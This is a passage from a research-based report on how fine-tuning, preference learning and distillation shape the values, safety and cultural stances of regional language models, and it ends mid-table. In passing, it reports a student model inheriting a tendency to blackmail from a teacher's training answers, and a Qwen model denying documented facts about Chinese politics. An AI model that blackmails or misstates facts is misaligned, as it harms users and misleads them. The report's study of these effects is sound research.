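This fits the main result of *Value Drifts* and helps explain it. Ordinary preference data resemble the balanced set because their effects on the model's stances are small or cancel out, so the model mostly keeps the stances it learned in SFT. The order of training also matters. A regional developer who applies SFT to an existing assistant may replace the stances from its original preference training, provided the new data take positions on the same topics. The Basque team's model may have changed less than this suggests, since its training answers came from Meta's own assistant and probably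 expressed similar views.

When one party's answers were the majority in the training data, the models gave that party's answers even more often than they appeared in the data. This also contradicts the simple model of SFT, in which a model's answers settle at the proportions in its training data. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this overshoot. On questions that the training data didn't cover, the models shifted in the same direction, but by less.

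A developer who wants a model to reproduce the spread of opinion in a country could copy the national proportions into the SFT data exactly and still get a model that overstates the majority view. However, the experiment trained almost entirely on multiple-choice questions, so the effect may be weaker when the training data is a normal mix of recipes, emails and code.

### Gemini and OLMo: safety after each stage

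The experiments so far used small models and datasets chosen for research. Google DeepMind used commercial models and its own data to compare Gemini models given only SFT with the finished products, and found very little difference in safety. Bhatia and colleagues now cite this comparison as a sign that their finding applies beyond values.

It measured different things, however. The team gave the models ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which they could cheat. It also gave them 50,000 prompts from users of Google's AI Studio and had another model look for unwanted behaviour in the responses. None of the tests was designed to find out which side the models take on contested issues such as abortion, so the final stages of training could have shifted Gemini's political stances without affecting these results.

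The comparison also leaves out pretraining. Google DeepMind attributes the effect to pretraining and SFT combined, but didn't publish scores for the models before SFT. The experiment therefore shows that the later stages added little, but not how much of the effect came from pretraining and how much from SFT.

OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage, allows the full comparison. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often its 7-billion-parameter versions gave unsafe answers on two tests:

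| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Final assistant, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |

SFT made by far the largest difference here too, but DPO then raised the rate of unsafe answers. On AILuminate, the finished assistant gave about twice as many unsafe answers as the SFT-only version. This conflicts with the Gemini result, where the later stages changed little.

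Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found the same pattern in the model's values, with those related to safety becoming stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. They could partly predict the changes from the preference data before any training, but most of the effect came from the model refusing less often. This is consistent with the decline in neutral answers in *Value Drifts*. In both cases, the apparent change in values may largely be a change in willingness to answer.

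The Gemini and OLMo results probably conflict because Google and OLMo's developers used different preference and reinforcement learning data. These methods don't inherently preserve or weaken refusals. For a regional developer, the OLMo figures mean that stopping at SFT doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, at least in English and with carefully prepared data.

### Traits that survive filtering

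If the example answers set a model's stances, a developer might try to prevent unwanted ones by deleting the answers that express them. Google DeepMind's follow-up experiments suggest that this often fails, as it did with the Gemini model that inherited uncertainty about the current year.

To see how such traits spread, the team varied how many of the 10,000 training answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than from the models that had originally supplied OLMo's data. The student's doubts about the date grew steadily with Gemini's share. The tendency to blackmail spread more easily, increasing even when Gemini supplied the answers to just 89 safety-related prompts, less than 1 per cent of the data.

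The researchers don't know what in the remaining answers carries these traits. Some answers may contain mild versions that a filter misses. The student may also learn the whole character of the sort of assistant that would write such answers, including parts that the data never show. The team considers the steady increase in the mixing experiment mild, inconclusive evidence for the second explanation.

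Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, repeated the experiment with public models and included a political trait. The teacher was Qwen3.5 9B, which often refuses to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs, or repeats the Chinese government's account. It denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts in a set of test questions. Conmy had it answer 20,000 general prompts and trained a base version of Llama 3.2 3B on the answers. A filter found only four examples on politically sensitive Chinese subjects, which Conmy removed.

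| Training data for Llama | Documented facts denied |
|---|---|
| None | about 1% |
| Qwen's answers to general prompts, with sensitive Chinese subjects removed | about 35% |
| Qwen's answers to general prompts and to 660 questions about China | 48% |
| Qwen's answers to general prompts, Gemma 3's answers to the 660 questions | about 5% |

The student had picked up most of its teacher's censorship from answers that had nothing to do with China. The hidden signals in the owl experiment passed only between models that shared a base model, so they probably don't explain the transfer from Qwen to Llama. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that answers about politics in general may have caused the transfer, which would make the result less mysterious.

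Conmy's result suggests that GaMS3, which also had a Qwen teacher, could have picked up that teacher's views on Chinese politics from conversations about other topics. But it may not have, because its teacher was a different Qwen model, the replies were translated, and Conmy trained a much smaller student with a high learning rate. Asking GaMS3 the same questions in Slovene would be an easy way to find out.

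The last row of the table is encouraging for small teams, because just 660 answers from a more honest model removed most of the inherited censorship. A developer who knows which subjects are sensitive could commission a few hundred good answers from native speakers, which would probably achieve more than deleting thousands of suspect ones. But this method works only for problems that someone has thought to look for.

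A milder lean can spread in the same way. Liu, Xu and colleagues used Llama models with a Democratic or Republican lean as teachers for three smaller models. The smaller models picked up the lean even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

### From one language to another

None of these experiments trained a model in one language and measured its stances in another. Alpaca leans towards supportive answers, and developers in many countries translated it. Their models probably inherited some of that lean, since an essay that supports climate action still supports it when translated into Italian. This is an inference, because Bhatia and colleagues trained only on the English version, and nobody appears to have measured a model's stances before and after training on a translated one. The lean could be weaker if the base model had already learned other views from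 text in the target language.

An older study, *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024), did look at changes in values across languages. It mainly used the smallest version of mT5, a multilingual model from Google with 300 million parameters. The researchers trained the model further on 2,000 sentences from English news articles, or from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. Before and after this training, the model completed 237 statements based on the World Values Survey in 13 languages. For example, it had to choose whether doing interesting work is "important" or "unimportant".

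Training on Wikipedia or news changed 7 to 35 per cent of the answers, depending on the languages, and training on the religious texts changed 9 to 43 per cent. Training on 10,000 sentences instead of 2,000 usually changed more answers. Choenni and colleagues concluded that the amount of training data mattered more than its language or source. On average, only 14 per cent of the changes were unique to one training language.

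The content of the texts does not explain the direction of the changes very well either. Training on the Quran raised the correlation between the model's German answers and the survey results from Germany by 0.18, compared with 0.11 for training on the Bible. Training on the Quran also moved the model's Urdu answers slightly further from the survey results in Pakistan.

This seems to contradict *Value Drifts*, in which the source of the data made a large difference, but the two studies used very different training data. Alpaca and WildChat contain answers to questions much like those in the test, whereas a verse of scripture or a sentence from Wikipedia rarely shows a model how to answer a survey. The small mT5 also had to choose between two words, and its answers matched the surveys poorly from the start. Many of its choices may have been close to random, so almost any further training could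 have changed them. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a developer fine-tunes a modern model on translated conversations.

The same training affected different test languages differently, and Farsi answers changed much more than the others whatever the model had trained on. This is a reason for caution about the English experiments, because a model fine-tuned on Slovene answers might change its stances by different amounts in Slovene and English.

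### Training on survey answers

A more direct approach is to train the model on a country's own survey results. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (*From Surveys to Narratives*, 2025) did this for ten cultures, including Korean, Turkish, Greek and Brazilian. For each, they trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on answers from the World Values Survey. They then tested whether it helped the model judge which texts people from that culture would find offensive.

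If the training worked as intended, each adapter should do best on texts from its own culture. The team's measure, C-DIST, divides each adapter's score on those texts by the best score any adapter achieved on them, then averages the results over the ten cultures. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the Greek one has the best score, 40, Korean contributes 0.75. A C-DIST of 1 means every adapter did at least as well as the others on its own culture's texts.

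The team also tried adding two kinds of descriptive text: Wikipedia articles about each culture, and NormAd, a collection of short situations that illustrate social norms.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey answers and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

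Llama's adapters trained only on survey answers often judged another culture's texts better than their own culture's. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that such training blurs the differences between cultures and that adding descriptive text consistently helps. Their figures support the second claim only when NormAd is added to the survey answers. Adding Wikipedia lowered the score for two of the three models, and using all three sources together never helped.

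Qwen's high C-DIST scores are also hard to interpret. C-DIST would be 1 if all ten adapters performed identically, since each would tie for the best score. Qwen's adapters may have learned to differ by culture, or the training may have had little effect on the model.

Part of what the adapters learned was how to give usable answers, which has nothing to do with culture. Before training, 21 per cent of the Llama assistant's responses were unusable, for example because it hadn't picked one of the options. Training on the survey cut this to 11 per cent.

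These results seem to differ from those of the partisan experiment, in which survey answers steered a model almost anywhere between the two parties, because the tests were different. The partisan experiment tested the models on further survey questions, while Adilazuarda and colleagues tested them on a practical judgement. A model can evidently learn to answer a questionnaire as a Korean would without getting better at recognising what Koreans find offensive. This is not very surprising, since Yao and colleagues found a similar gap in people. Survey data are cheap and exist for most countries, but a developer who trains on them and then checks the result with the same survey could easily overestimate how much the model has changed.

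## Trials that add preference learning in languages other than English

The Slovene developers skipped preference learning, and the Estonian developers did not measure its effect separately. But a Finnish team published scores for the same model before and after direct preference optimization (DPO).

### Finnish before and after DPO

In *Got Compute, but No Data*, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) started from Poro 34B, a base model trained on English, Finnish and code. They had little Finnish data for SFT or DPO, so they used Poro to translate English data. For SFT they used 4,692 English conversations from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, and 4,399 Finnish translations. For DPO they took 7,221 preference pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, of which 6,037 remained after translation and cleaning.

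They tested the models on IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as including a keyword or using a particular file format. The last column shows how often the model answered Finnish prompts in Finnish.

| Training | English instructions followed | Finnish instructions followed | Replies in Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, English only | 36.4% | 31.4% | 47.5% |
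| SFT, English and a tenth of the Finnish data | 40.0% | 32.7% | 90.0% |
| SFT, all data in both languages | 40.0% | 34.5% | 95.7% |
| The same, then DPO on English pairs | 43.6% | 36.7% | 94.7% |
| The same, then DPO on Finnish pairs | 41.8% | 36.0% | 95.5% |
| The same, then DPO on both | 44.7% | 37.8% | 95.5% |

DPO helped a little, and English preference pairs improved the Finnish results about as much as translated pairs did. The test has only 510 prompts, so the differences between the three DPO versions are too small to rank them with confidence. The model trained on both sets also had nearly twice as many pairs, so its lead may come from the extra data rather than from mixing languages.

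DPO did not make the model reply in Finnish more often. Zosa and colleagues suggest this is because both answers in each pair were in the same language, which fits the simple model of DPO.

The gain of two to three points is in formatting. A model can answer in the right file format whichever side it takes on immigration, so the Finnish scores are not evidence about values.

### Earlier multilingual trials

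In 2023 the Okapi project applied RLHF to models in 26 languages. According to *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026), Okapi's dataset has 52,000 instruction-answer pairs, 42,000 comparisons and 64,000 further instructions for each language. The comparisons were synthetic, and Zosa and colleagues describe the improvement over SFT as slight.

Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) covered 23 languages in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* and found that preference training in English also benefits other languages. They also pointed out that Okapi's models still did worse than large multilingual models trained only with SFT. A preference stage evidently can't make up for a weak base model or poor SFT data.

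*SambaLingo* (Csaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted Llama 2 to nine languages and finished with DPO. One of the nine was Slovene, so a Slovene model with a preference stage existed about two years before GaMS3. The team used ten English comparisons for every machine-translated one. The team could not find suitable Slovene chat models to compare its own with, so its results don't show that GaMS3's developers should have done the same.

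For Arabic and Hungarian, the team varied the amount of translated preference data while keeping the English data fixed. GPT-4 then compared each version with one trained on equal amounts of both:

| English pairs per translated pair | Arabic win rate | Hungarian win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.4% | 39.3% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| 3.3 | 34.6% | 45.8% |

A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the version was as good as the one with equal amounts. Csaki and colleagues conclude that a developer needs very little preference data in the target language. That conclusion is reasonable for Hungarian, but the Arabic model lost nearly two thirds of its comparisons. The versions with fewer translated pairs also had fewer pairs in total, so some of the loss may come from having less data overall rather than from the language of the data.

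The team also compared translated preference data with human-written data in Russian. The model trained on the translated data won 50.5 per cent of the time, effectively a tie. However, the translated pairs came from UltraFeedback and the human-written ones from OpenAssistant, which differ in subject matter and quality, so the team warns against taking the tie as proof that translated data are as good as native data.

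### Cultural questions rated by native speakers

CARE is a preference dataset about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and training on it comes closer to testing values. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions and about 31,700 answers for it. Nine language models wrote nearly all the answers. Many questions came from existing datasets, and others from native speakers with experience abroad, who searched social media for posts about culture shock. Native speakers then rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted their culture's expectations.

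The team used the best-rated and worst-rated answers to each question as a preference pair. It then tested the trained models on 150 further questions per culture. GPT-4o scored each answer by how well it matched a human-written one, and its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native speakers.

The table gives average scores out of 10 for Chinese and Arabic, where the team also had translated UltraFeedback pairs to compare with:

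| Model | Language | Before | SFT on CARE | DPO on translated UltraFeedback | DPO on CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Chinese | 6.49 | 6.44 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Arabic | 5.33 | 5.46 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Chinese | 7.29 | 5.40 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arabic | 4.62 | 4.70 | 4.85 | 5.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 3.78 | 3.81 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic | 3.30 | 3.44 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
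| Mistral 7B | Chinese | 3.53 | 2.63 | 3.31 | 3.61 |
| Mistral 7B | Arabic | 2.11 | 1.36 | 2.22 | 2.39 |

With Japanese included, DPO on CARE improved the score in all twelve combinations of model and language, while SFT lowered it in seven. For a regional developer, two features of the experiment weaken this apparently strong argument for preference learning.

First, the models had already been trained as assistants. SFT on a few hundred or a thousand new answers can damage behavior that the original developer trained with far more data, and Qwen's fall from 7.29 to 5.40 in Chinese suggests that it did. A base model has no such behavior to lose, so the experiment is better evidence about how to adjust an existing assistant than about how to make a new one.

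The two methods also used different answers to the same questions. The answers for DPO came from nine models, including GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, so a small model trained on the best of them may have gained from the larger models' knowledge as well as from the native speakers' choices.

The comparison with UltraFeedback is cleaner because both versions used DPO. CARE did better in seven of eight cases, though often by a small margin, and the generic translated pairs were very slightly ahead for Llama in Arabic. Guo and colleagues say that the generic datasets were 3 to 17 times as large. That is true for Arabic and Japanese, but the Chinese translation of UltraFeedback had about 1,700 pairs, compared with 1,513 training questions in CARE. Native judgements on cultural questions are probably more useful per pair than translated general ones, but the translated pairs alone would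 still have improved most of these models.

The paper also concludes that preference learning strengthens good models and does little for weak ones. Mistral's results fit this, with gains of 0.08 in Chinese, 0.27 in Arabic and 0.01 in Japanese. But Llama started almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and gained 1.10 points, the largest improvement of all, so a low starting score is a poor guide to whether preference learning will help.

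For Japanese, the team could compare the effect of preference learning with that of earlier training, because researchers in Tokyo had already adapted all three non-Chinese models with Japanese text and instructions, producing versions called Swallow.

| Original model | Original | Original, then DPO on CARE | Swallow | Swallow, then DPO on CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
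| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

Adapting the model to Japanese raised its score by one to three points, and preference learning then added 0.1 to 0.4. A team with money for only one of the two would gain more by spending it on Japanese text and instructions.

CARE had only nine main raters (two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers), and nine others each checked a sample of 75 questions. The raters agreed closely, but this is partly because the team left out highly controversial subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. It excluded them because people's views on them diverge. A typical question in the "opinion" category is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and the model answer says that some do and many don't.

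Much of the test therefore measures knowledge. Native speakers could immediately answer only 17 per cent of the Japanese questions about cultural entities and 20 per cent of the Arabic questions about language and proverbs. The gains from CARE are good evidence that native preferences can make a model better informed about a culture and more tactful, but they do not show whether its stance on a disputed question would change.

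### A closer contest in Arabic

SFT did much better in a later Arabic trial. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) introduces ArabPref, a dataset of behaviour that people in each of the 22 Arab League countries would prefer or discourage. Its advice on alcohol, for instance, ranges from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon.

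The team trained three chat models on ArabPref combined with the Arabic part of CARE, using SFT, DPO or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that needs only answers marked as good or bad. GPT-4o rated the cultural appropriateness of their Arabic answers from 1 to 5:

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.13 | 3.36 | 3.76 | 3.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.89 | 3.94 | 4.27 | 4.32 |
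| Jais 7B | 3.40 | 4.42 | 4.28 | 3.86 |

SFT ranked first for Jais, the only one of the three models built for Arabic, and gave all three their best overall scores in English. Its main failure was on literacy, a separate criterion, where Qwen's Arabic score fell from 3.98 to 2.60. The figures support Liang and colleagues' conclusion that no method is best for every model and language.

SFT also reportedly did worse than DPO and KTO on a multiple-choice test of Arab customs, but that comparison is unreliable because the SFT models were trained on a different dataset.

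The team built ArabPref from English descriptions of behaviour in travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing database, which Gemini 2.5 Flash turned into preference pairs. Forty annotators, nearly all living in the countries concerned, then checked the test data and rejected 15 per cent of the English candidates. The paper describes no quality checks on the training pairs, so a similar share of them may be wrong. The models may have learned partly what travel writers tell visitors about Arab countries, which is useful for etiquette but is not the same as what people there believe.

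### Whose opinions a preference stage favours

One objection to adding preference learning is that preference data reflect values too. A Slovene model that skips this stage avoids the influence of the raters' opinions.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, looked for such a shift in nine models based on Llama 2 and Mistral. They used 245 questions from international opinion surveys that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it.

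The base version of Llama 2 resembled Nigerian opinion more than American opinion by 2.5 percentage points, while Llama 2 Chat, the finished assistant, resembled American opinion more by 3.5 points. Between the base and chat versions, the lean towards American over Jordanian opinion grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and the lean towards American over Chinese opinion grew from 1.4 to 3.1. The balance between the United States and Germany or Australia did not change significantly. The other assistants showed similar trends.

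These shifts are real but modest, and preference learning may not have caused them. Meta never released the version of Llama 2 Chat between SFT and RLHF, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage caused its shift. Another part of the study separates the stages. Models read transcripts of a guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and had to name the secret word. SFT raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. The preference stage changed accuracy much less. The task measures comprehension rather than opinion, but the results show that SFT alone can favour speakers of American English.

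The study also examined the reward model used to train the assistant Starling 7B. This reward model had learned from GPT-4's rankings of answers. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, filled in 181 different countries as answers and recorded the scores. The resulting ranking closely matched how favourably Americans had rated 21 countries in a 2017 opinion poll, with a correlation of 0.93, though Morocco and Slovenia were also among the highest-scoring countries.

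Yet the assistant trained with this reward model did not adopt its ranking of countries. The assistant's preferences stayed close to those of the Mistral base model. Ryan and colleagues think this is because preference training did not include questions of this kind, so the reward model never scored answers to them. If so, developers who borrow a reward model can limit its influence by choosing the prompts, although a general collection of user prompts will usually include some contested subjects.

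This fits *Value Drifts*, where ordinary preference pairs mostly changed stances less than pairs whose answers were written to disagree. The objection is therefore right in principle, but how much it matters depends on the prompts and pairs. It is a weak reason to prefer SFT, since SFT's example answers can carry the same opinions.

Native raters would bring their own values, and these might be what the developer wants. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated answers by six models to culturally sensitive questions. In one case, they gave an average of 1.33 to an answer that treated the family as a purely relative idea, and 5.00 to one based on the community's shared norms. They marked down general-purpose models mainly for a secular or "both-sides" treatment of matters they regarded as settled, and Arabic-centred models for errors about scripture.

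Pairs built from such ratings would have a clear value gap, unlike most pairs in CARE. Training on them would probably make a model more acceptable to the majority and less willing to present dissenting views. A developer would have to decide whether that is an improvement, and a higher average rating isn't enough to show that it is.

### Borrowing preferences

A team without native comparisons can borrow the effects of preference learning in several ways, and each brings in somebody else's judgements.

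The easiest way to add preference learning is to train on English preference pairs and hope that the effect transfers, as the Finnish and Estonian developers did. The model then learns the preferences of the English dataset's raters. Transfer is easy to overestimate, because supposedly English data often contain other languages. Ryan and colleagues found that 13 per cent of the SFT data for Tülu 2, a model meant for English, was in other languages, and the model's question answering improved in most of the languages tested. Zephyr, whose SFT data were 99.9 per cent English, got significantly worse at the same task in six of nine languages. These results reflect both SFT and preference learning, so they don't rule out transfer from preference pairs alone.

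*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* describes a more elaborate version. The model first trains on preference comparisons in several languages with plenty of data, in a way designed to make later adaptation easy, and is then adapted to a new language with as few as 100 examples. Even a very small community could collect that many, though most of what the model learns about good answers would still come from the other languages.

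#### AI feedback with a local reward model

The developers of AceGPT, an Arabic model from 2023, used AI feedback instead of human comparisons to train a reward model intended to reflect local culture and values. AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, report that AceGPT performed best among open Arabic models on a test of Arabic culture and values. They credit its localised training as a whole, which also included fine-tuning on Arabic data, so we can't tell from this result how much the reward model contributed.

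This approach can combine entirely local questions with judgements that are not local. If a model trained mostly on English text chooses the better of two Arabic answers, the reward model learns Arab values as that model represents them. Native speakers would need to check a sample of the judging model's choices on contested subjects.

#### Adding the difference between two models

*Chat Vector* (2023) proposed the chat vector merging that the Estonian developers later used. It starts from a version of Llama 2 with continued pretraining in another language:

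new model = adapted base model + (Meta's assistant − Meta's base model)

The paper proposes this as a replacement for both SFT and RLHF, and reports that fine-tuning the adapted model before adding the difference works best.

The chat vector contains Meta's preferences along with everything else that Meta's later training changed in Llama 2. Ryan and colleagues found that this training shifted the model towards American opinion. Adding the vector to a Thai or Estonian model could carry over that shift, but no one seems to have checked. The developer could easily do so by asking the model the same survey questions before and after adding the vector.

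#### Learning from corrected translations

Translation companies already own a kind of preference data: human corrections of machine translations, which are by design better than the originals. In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) turned such corrections into preference pairs, with the raw translation as the rejected answer. They used 100 pairs for each of eight languages, including Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant.

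The corrected and uncorrected versions in each pair are meant to say the same thing, so the pairs should teach the model about language without changing its stance. They are a promising remedy for translationese, and they reflect the preferences of the translators who made the corrections. They are largely untested for this purpose. The study compares several preference methods with each other but not with SFT, and all the training prompts ask for a translation. Some of the data are also useless, since one of the paper's examples has identical chosen and rejected answers.

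### A Thai assistant trained on a teacher's probabilities

The most complete recent alternative comes from Thailand. In *Typhoon-S*, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) set out to build an assistant without preference pairs or large-scale reinforcement learning, on a budget a university could afford. Training the 8-billion-parameter version took about two days on eight GPUs.

The starting point was ThaiLLM-8B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 base model with continued pretraining on 64 billion tokens of Thai text. The assistant training then had two stages:

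1. SFT used 340,000 examples. Of these, 200,000 came from the English Tülu 3 collection, 100,000 taught the model to use software tools, and 40,000 were in Thai. The Thai prompts were partly translations of real English ones, and a large Qwen3 model wrote the answers.
2. On-policy distillation used 160,000 of the same examples. In a quarter of the training steps, the new model wrote its own answer. In the rest, it worked with an existing one. At every token, a larger Qwen3 model supplied its probabilities for what should come next, and training moved the new model's probabilities towards them.

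The second stage gives the model much more information than SFT. An example answer shows one acceptable next word, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other words are nearly as good and which are wrong. Training on the model's own answers teaches it how to continue after its own mistakes. But nobody marks one complete answer as better than another, so this is not preference learning.

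To test each ingredient, the team trained a smaller Qwen3 model with and without the second stage, and with and without the Thai data:

| Training | Thai chat, out of 10 | Thai instructions followed | Mixed Thai and English | Thai exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without Thai data | 4.36 | 57.4% | 34.4% | 62.1% |
| SFT | 5.67 | 73.4% | 65.4% | 61.3% |
| SFT and distillation without Thai data | 6.28 | 72.6% | 80.8% | 59.3% |
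| SFT and distillation | 6.44 | 76.0% | 93.4% | 61.2% |

The third column measures whether the model can write the mix of Thai and some English that Thai speakers normally use. Distillation helped most on this measure. Passing on only the teacher's most likely words, instead of its probabilities for every word, reduced the score from 93.4 to 69.8 per cent. Neither the Thai data nor distillation improved the exam results, which suggests that the knowledge they test comes from the base model.

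The Thai data mattered far more for SFT alone than for the full method. A team with few native examples might therefore gain more from distilling from a good teacher model than from translating another hundred thousand conversations. No model in the experiment received extra SFT in place of distillation, so some of the gain may come from more training.

The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2 on a set of Thai tests, compared with 66.7 for Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B assistant. It was better at Thai chat and exams but worse at following Thai instructions. It scored lower than Qwen3-8B on the full set of English and Thai tests, mainly because of lower scores in science, mathematics and programming.

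The team also trained a separate Thai legal model with reinforcement learning. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, compared each final answer with a reference answer and rewarded correct ones. On questions about Thai law, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant with search tools answered 46 per cent correctly before this training and 78 per cent after it, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-5 with comparable tools. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a regional model greatly without any preference data, provided that the questions have correct answers, unlike questions such as whether Thailand should admit more migrants.

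Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai present their method as a way for a country to control its model's weights, data and training. It achieves much of that, but Alibaba made the original base model, the model that wrote the Thai answers and the teacher model in the second stage. Any preferences Alibaba trained into the last two could reach Thai users. This is a practical concern because, in the earlier experiment, a Llama model picked up Qwen's denials about Chinese history from unrelated answers, and distillation copies a teacher's behaviour more fully than training on example answers does. None of the Thai tests covers a contested political subject, so a model could pass them all and still answer questions on such subjects as its teacher would.

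## Surveys and a user study of finished regional models

Agarwal and colleagues asked models about contested political subjects, which none of the Thai tests covered. They tested six finished models built for Indian users (Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2, Nanda, Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra) and six general ones (GPT-4o, Aya, Gemma, Mistral 3.1, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). The Indian models have 7 to 24 billion parameters. Four of them derive from general models in the study, so the results also give a rough idea of what adaptation changed.

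### A map of values

The first test used ten questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important God is in the respondent's life. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use the answers to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put personal freedom and participation first.

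Each model answered each of the ten questions 100 times, and the team calculated its position on the map the same way as a country's. When the questions were in English and didn't mention India, the United States was closer to India on the map than any of the six models built for Indians.

Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the general ones about 20 per cent closer to India, but the Indian ones only 6 per cent. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18 per cent closer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a shift towards the United States that also happened to bring the models closer to India. Under some of these prompts, Sarvam-M was closer to India than the United States is. Its parent, Mistral 3.1, was closer still, so the adaptation probably wasn't the cause.

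### Indian and American opinion

The second test used 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans gave clearly different answers. For each question, the team compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answers with the shares of people who chose them. Similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, so identical distributions score 1. The team then calculated a cultural alignment differential (CAD) and a normalised version (nCAD):

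CAD = similarity to India − similarity to the United States

nCAD = CAD / (1 − similarity between India and the United States)

Suppose a model's answers have a similarity of 0.50 to Indian opinion and 0.62 to American opinion, and the two countries have a similarity of 0.40 to each other. The CAD is 0.50 − 0.62 = −0.12. Dividing by 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 gives an nCAD of −0.20, so the answers are closer to American opinion by a fifth of the maximum. The maximum is 0.60 because, by the triangle inequality, a model's distance from one country's opinion can't exceed its distance from the other's plus the distance between the two countries. The nCAD therefore always lies between −1 and +1.

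The table gives the average similarities for English questions that don't mention India. GPT-4o is missing because OpenAI's service did not supply the probabilities needed for the test.

| Model | Parent in the study | Similarity to India | Similarity to US | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B | | 0.33 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | | 0.47 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.14 |
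| Gemma 7B | | 0.23 | 0.34 | −0.11 |
| Aya 8B | | 0.29 | 0.38 | −0.09 |
| Sarvam-M 24B | Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.44 | 0.55 | −0.11 |
| Krutrim-2 12B | | 0.35 | 0.46 | −0.11 |
| Nanda 10B | | 0.54 | 0.61 | −0.07 |
| Airavata 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Gajendra 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Aryabhatta 8B | Gemma 7B | 0.59 | 0.57 | +0.02 |

No model leaned significantly towards Indian opinion. Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda leaned significantly towards American opinion, and Sarvam-M's average nCAD was −0.22. Asking the questions entirely in Hindi did make Aryabhatta and Gajendra lean significantly towards Indian opinion, but by only 7 and 4 per cent of the maximum.

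All four Indian models with a parent in the study have a higher similarity to Indian opinion than the parent does, which the CAD does not show. Sarvam-M's similarity to India is 0.44, compared with 0.33 for its parent, Mistral, but its similarity to the United States rose by about as much, so its lean hardly changed.

This may not be a real improvement, because a model can score well by answering almost at random. For example, when asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern their country, 30 per cent of Indians said very good, 23 per cent somewhat good, 11 per cent somewhat bad and 17 per cent very bad, and 19 per cent refused to answer. Among Americans, 63 per cent said very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent, which is more extreme than opinion in either country. A model that spread its answers evenly over the five options would get an nCAD of about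 +0.6 on this question, only because Indian opinion is spread more evenly than American opinion.

The team showed the options in up to 24 different orders and averaged the results. This is sensible, but it gives a model that always favours the first option a nearly even spread. The balanced scores of Airavata, Gajendra and Aryabhatta may therefore partly reflect weak comprehension.

### Customs and etiquette

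Two further tests had correct answers. The first had 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs and 20 about American ones. The table shows how the share of correct answers differed between each parent and the Indian model derived from it:

| Parent and Indian model | Indian customs | American customs |
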